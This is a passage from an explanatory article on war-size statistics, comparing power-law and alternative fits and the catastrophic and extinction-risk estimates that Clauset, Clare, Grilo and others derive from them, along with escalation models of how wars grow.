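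The results also depend on which list of wars is used. Adding civil wars made it easier for Spagat and van Weezel to reject the no-change hypothesis, which they attributed to the larger sample. Switching between the Correlates of War and Gleditsch's data made little difference. Spagat and colleagues found a larger difference in *After the Hemoclysm* when they used a completely different list, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. It includes many wars that the Correlates of War list of interstate wars omits because Britain and France did not recognise one of the sides. Most of these were in the nineteenth century, so omitting them makes that century seem more peaceful than it was.

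In the Project Mars data, 1.34 wars began per year from 1800 to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few would be below 0.0001. For wars above the median size, the p-value was just over 0.03. For the largest quarter there was no good evidence of a slowdown, though Spagat and colleagues calculated that their test would probably miss a moderate one. The decline was in the number of wars, which Clauset had found stable. The typical war killed more people, in absolute terms, after 1950 than before.

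The break date can change the result even when the measure and the wars stay the same. When Spagat and van Weezel split the Correlates of War interstate wars at the end of 1945, α barely changed, from 1.54 before to 1.55 after. Hjort split them in 1965 and got 1.45 before and 1.93 after. Several studies point to a break around 1950, but they use largely the same wars, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

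### A fortyfold difference in risk

A change in α that is hard to detect can greatly alter the risk of a world war. The Second World War was about 2,356 times the size of Hjort's 7,061-death threshold. Under his earlier exponent of 1.451, the chance that a war above the threshold grows that large is 2,356^(−0.451), or about 3%. Under the later exponent of 1.927, it is 2,356^(−0.927), or about 0.075%, 40 times lower.

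Clauset's data contain 51 wars above the threshold in 181 years, or about 28 a century. At that rate, the chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War in the next hundred years would be about 58% with the earlier exponent and 2% with the later one.

Fifty-one wars are barely enough to detect such a shift. If the shift were real and a researcher had chosen 1965 in advance as the break, with 37 wars before it and 14 after, a test at the 5% level would detect it only about 58% of the time. Having to search for the date would lower that chance further.

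The exponent since 1965 is also very uncertain. With only 14 wars, the 95% interval for α runs from about 1.5 to 2.5. The chance that a war above the threshold reaches the size of the Second World War is about 2% at the low end of that interval, not far below the earlier risk, and about 0.001% at the high end. Both estimates assume that the power law holds for wars far larger than any since 1965.

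## From war statistics to estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk, 2018 to 2026

The record of past wars can provide a base rate for future ones, a first estimate of risk that ignores whatever is special about the present. The calculation requires estimates of N, the number of wars that will begin in some period, and p, the chance that any one of them exceeds a given size. The chance of at least one war that large is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when the result is small. Clauset used this kind of calculation to estimate a 0.43 chance of another war the size of the Second World War within a century. He and others have also applied it to wars far larger than any on record.

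### A billion battle deaths

In his 2018 paper, Clauset used his stationary model to estimate, as an illustration, that the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, with a range of 383 to 11,489 years. He warned against reading this as a prediction. The estimate assumes that wars will keep arising in the same way for more than a thousand years.

His fitted power law gives nearly the same median wait, about 1,320 years. Under this model, by the same calculation as for a war the size of the Second World War, any new war has about a one in a thousand chance of reaching a billion battle deaths. The chance of a war that large in the next century is about 5%. Changing α by its margin of 0.07 in either direction moves the median wait to about 580 or 3,000 years, so uncertainty about α probably explains much of the published range.

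Clauset and Pinker held similar views on this point. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* quotes a 2012 passage in which Pinker wrote that a war with a billion dead was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". Clauset also looks beyond the stationary model when he considers the future. In an interview for Nautilus' *Here's why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he called himself an optimist because broader evidence suggests that the risk of a large war is falling among some nations.

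### From a billion deaths to extinction

Stephen Clare, who researches conflict between great powers, extended the calculation to human extinction. He started from Braumoeller's power law for battle deaths, which gives any new war about a 1 in 100 chance of matching the First World War, a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 30 million battle deaths and a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. Clauset's curve gives almost the same figure for 8 billion, 3.3 in 10,000. If a war begins every two years, 38 or 39 will begin in the 77 years to 2100, and the chance that at least one reaches 8 billion deaths is a little over 1%.

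Clare's full estimate also allowed for the possibility that war has changed. He compared a "constant risk" hypothesis, under which great powers go to war about twice a century, with a "durable peace" hypothesis, under which the yearly chance is 80% lower. The first gives about a 21% chance of no great power war in 77 years (0.98^77), and the second about 73% (0.996^77). Before counting the years of peace, Clare gave constant risk 65% of his credence, mainly because the world still consists of independent states with no government above them. Bayes' rule then reverses the odds:

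0.65 × 0.21 / (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.73) ≈ 0.35.

With 35% on constant risk and 65% on durable peace, the chance of a great power war before 2100 is about 45%.

To estimate extinction risk, Clare doubled Braumoeller's figure to 6 in 10,000, because wars kill civilians as well as soldiers. Under the constant-risk hypothesis, this gives about a 2.3% chance of extinction by 2100. Under durable peace, he assumed 80% fewer wars, each half as likely to cause extinction, which gives about 0.23%. The weighted average is 0.95%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the constant-risk hypothesis.

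Two of these steps are weak. Clare admitted that he could not really set aside his knowledge of the long peace when choosing his starting credences, so he may have counted some of the evidence twice. He also applied credences based on great power wars to wars of every kind, although wars between states began more often after 1940 than before. The recent trend does not suggest an 80% fall either. According to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026), researchers at Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since their records began in 1946. But their count includes conflicts with far fewer than 1,000 deaths, so it cannot simply replace Clare's rate of one war every two years.

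Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety considered the same question and put the chance of an extinction-level war at 0.1%. They doubted that Braumoeller's model holds for wars that large, since killing everyone through war seems very hard.

### Beyond the largest war on record

A war with 8 billion battle deaths would be about 480 times the size of the Second World War, so small differences in the fitted curve produce large differences in the estimated chance of such a war. Lowering Clauset's α by 0.07 raises the chance that a given war reaches this size from 3.3 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10,000, while raising α by the same amount lowers it to about 1 in 10,000. The probabilities implied by Hjort's two exponents differ fortyfold at the size of the Second World War and about 760-fold at 8 billion deaths.

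Clare and Rani Martin later reviewed seven works that fitted a power law to war deaths, with estimates of α from 1.35 to 1.74. Only two of the works also included other curves, and in both, alternatives fitted about as well. One was the lognormal, a bell curve in the logarithm of war size, which eventually falls faster than any power law.

Replacing the power law with a lognormal does not by itself make the risk negligible. A rough check uses a lognormal for wars above 1,000 battle deaths, set so that half exceed 7,900 deaths and one in 95 reaches the size of the Second World War. Under this distribution, a war has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion deaths, a third of the power law's figure. Much lower estimates require the probability of larger wars to fall sharply somewhere beyond the largest war on record.

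There are reasons to expect such a bend. A power law implies that the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion is as likely as the step from 8 billion to 80 billion, which is impossible because it would kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb's dual distribution caps deaths at the world's population, but that cap does not determine how quickly the probability falls as deaths approach it. Clare himself asked how the Second World War could have escalated until it killed every Australian farmer. Leaders would also have strong reasons to stop before that point, and fighting would become logistically harder as armies and economies collapsed.

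The political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars were rarer than a power law would predict. They suggested that public pressure for peace grows as more of the population is drawn into a war, and that states can manage only a limited number of fronts and alliances. But their comparison used the 13 largest international wars, and an exponent estimated from 13 events is very imprecise.

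The main counterargument is that weapons have become more destructive. In the 1860s, the Paraguayan War may have killed a quarter of Paraguay's population, but no army of that period could have killed everyone on Earth. Clare and Martin argued that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons had removed this limit, and they found no technological reason for the distribution of war deaths to stop short of extinction. This means that an extinction-level war is possible, but not that its probability can be extrapolated from earlier wars.

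Estimates for new weapons also have to count civilians, because an escaped pathogen or famine after a nuclear war would kill mostly civilians, whom the data on battle deaths leave out. If as many civilians as soldiers died, a war would need only 4 billion battle deaths to cause extinction, and under Clauset's power law its probability would rise by a factor of 2^0.53, or about 1.4. Clare's doubling corresponds to about three civilian deaths for each soldier killed, close to the ratio in the Second World War. Neither adjustment covers a weapon that kills billions with hardly any fighting.

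*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) applies the same method to biological attacks, in what it calls a "naive" extrapolation. It assumes that the chance of an attack killing more than x people is x^(−0.5), which gives about 1.4 in 100,000 for 5 billion deaths. Assuming one attack a year, and guessing that a tenth of attacks that large would lead to extinction, it puts the risk at about 1.4 in a million per year. The result depends as much on the guess of a tenth as on the fitted exponent, and no past event provides evidence about that guess.

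In *Great power war*, a profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Clare first repeated the simple calculation with 50 wars in a century, got 1.5%, and judged it too high. He then added up the risk weapon by weapon instead. 80,000 Hours had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next century, and Clare attributed half of that to great power war. He assumed another 0.005% each for biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, for a total of 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

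His final estimate of the chance of an extinction-level war this century was 0.025% to 1%. The upper figure is close to the extrapolation from past wars. The lower figure depends on judgment about weapons, and four of its five parts are largely copied from the nuclear figure.

### One in 16 trillion

Vasco Grilo, who had criticised Clare's reliance on a power law, used much the same data to produce a far lower estimate of the risk of extinction by war. He took the Correlates of War figures for combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014, divided them by world population and kept the worst tenth of the years, about 20. He fitted 111 kinds of curve to the logarithms of these shares and assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths. The median result of the 100 best-fitting curves was a 6.36 × 10^(−14) chance of extinction by war in any year, or about one in 16 trillion. Clare's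 estimate of 0.95% by 2100 works out at about one in 8,000 a year, roughly two billion times higher.

Switching from wars to years explains almost none of this gap. When Grilo fitted an ordinary power law to his own figures, he got 0.0122% a year, against Clare's 0.0124%. He got exactly zero with a generalised Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case but also allows a tail that ends at a finite size. Both curves fitted the 20 or so years closely.

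Grilo's choice to take the median of the 100 results mattered just as much. Their average is 0.132% a year, about ten times Clare's figure. Grilo preferred the median because a few extreme curves can dominate an average. Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on the analysis, argued for something close to the average because, if the data cannot show which curve is right, the overall probability is the average of the curves' probabilities, each weighted by the chance that its curve is correct.

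Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because even a 1% chance that the ordinary power law is correct adds about one in a million to the annual risk of extinction, some 19 million times Grilo's estimate. Grilo did make a good case for giving less weight to the curves that imply the highest risk. He calculated that for the annual risk to be as high as Clare's estimate, a war that killed at least a tenth of humanity in a year would need to have about a 15% chance of killing everyone.

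The best-fitting curves are also hard to believe at less extreme sizes. The median of the ten best fits gives zero probability of a year in which war kills 1% of humanity, although on Grilo's assumptions war killed about 0.3% in the worst year in the data. Clauset read a draft and told Grilo that the draft's measure of fit is a poor guide for heavy-tailed data. He regarded such calculations as thought experiments and did not think anyone should trust their numbers.

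Clare conceded that his earlier estimates had been too high and that he should have given more weight to models other than the power law. In a later exchange he said they might have been about ten times too high, which would put the risk near the Samotsvety forecasters' 0.1%. He still thought Grilo's estimate was much too low.

One of his objections was that Grilo treated each year as a separate draw, even though a war that kills millions one year is likely to kill many the next. Grilo answered that extinction depends on how many people die relative to how many are alive. A war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not end humanity if births continued, and world population grew by almost 5% during the Second World War. Both points are fair, but the choice of whether to treat years separately hardly affected the power-law result.

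Clare also doubted that wars fought with cannons and horses belong in the same distribution as wars between nuclear powers. Grilo replied that the destructive capacity of nuclear arsenals had fallen since the 1960s, and that greater capacity to do damage can also deter war. Clare still worried that almost no evidence could raise a starting estimate of one in 16 trillion to a level he found reasonable, given the war in Ukraine and more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Grilo said the figure was only a starting point based on past deaths and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. An estimate that uncertain gives little reason to rule out much higher risks.

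### How wars grow

Part of Clare's reason for keeping some faith in the power law was that theory offers an explanation for it, whereas he had seen none for the rival curves. The escalation study by Clauset and colleagues adds to that explanation by following wars from year to year. If x_t is the number of battle deaths in year t, the escalation factor is

λ_t = x_(t+1) / x_t.

A factor of 2 means deaths doubled from one year to the next, and 0.5 means they halved. A war's final size depends on its first-year deaths, its length and the sequence of these factors.

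The data come from the Peace Research Institute Oslo and cover 1946 to 2008. They yield 1,415 escalation factors from civil wars but only 97 from wars between states and similar conflicts. In 44% of the civil war cases, deaths stayed the same, probably because the dataset often spreads a total evenly over several years. Otherwise, large increases were about as common as equally large decreases. Each further year of war carried about a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would rise at least tenfold.

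Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less intense, while large interstate wars showed no such tendency. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a civil war draws on the population of a single state, and that rebels have trouble finding more fighters and money. States can conscript and tax, and their allies can join in.

Their model of civil wars drew each war's length, first-year deaths and escalation factors from the data, and had no parameters they could adjust to fit the real wars better. When they set every escalation factor to 1, the model produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths.

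The evidence for interstate wars is less direct. There were too few yearly observations to build the same model, so Clauset and colleagues adapted the one for civil wars. They multiplied first-year deaths by 20, removed the tendency of large wars to subside and applied two escalation factors per year instead of one. The adapted model matched the 95 interstate wars since 1823 well, but they had chosen the changes with interstate wars in mind. The match shows that escalation could produce Richardson's power law, but not that it did. Clauset and colleagues published the study in *Science Advances* on 5 August 2026. Its abstract calls escalation a "plausible mechanism" for the law, which is more cautious than the preprint's claim that escalation can explain the law.

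The mechanism makes wars larger than any on record easier to imagine, since it requires only more of the escalation that has already happened, but it does not determine how likely they are. Suppose a war is killing a million soldiers a year. It could reach a billion a year by growing tenfold three years in a row. If each step has a 1% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of this is about one in a million. The war could also grow a thousandfold in one year. Under the power law that Clauset and colleagues fitted to the escalation factors, that is about 60 times more likely, but this estimate again extrapolates to events nobody has observed.

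The model also does not account for the finite size of populations or for weapons that could kill tens of millions of people within hours. Civil wars show that some mechanism can restrain escalation. If interstate wars have one that takes effect only at sizes no war has yet reached, it would not be detectable in these data.
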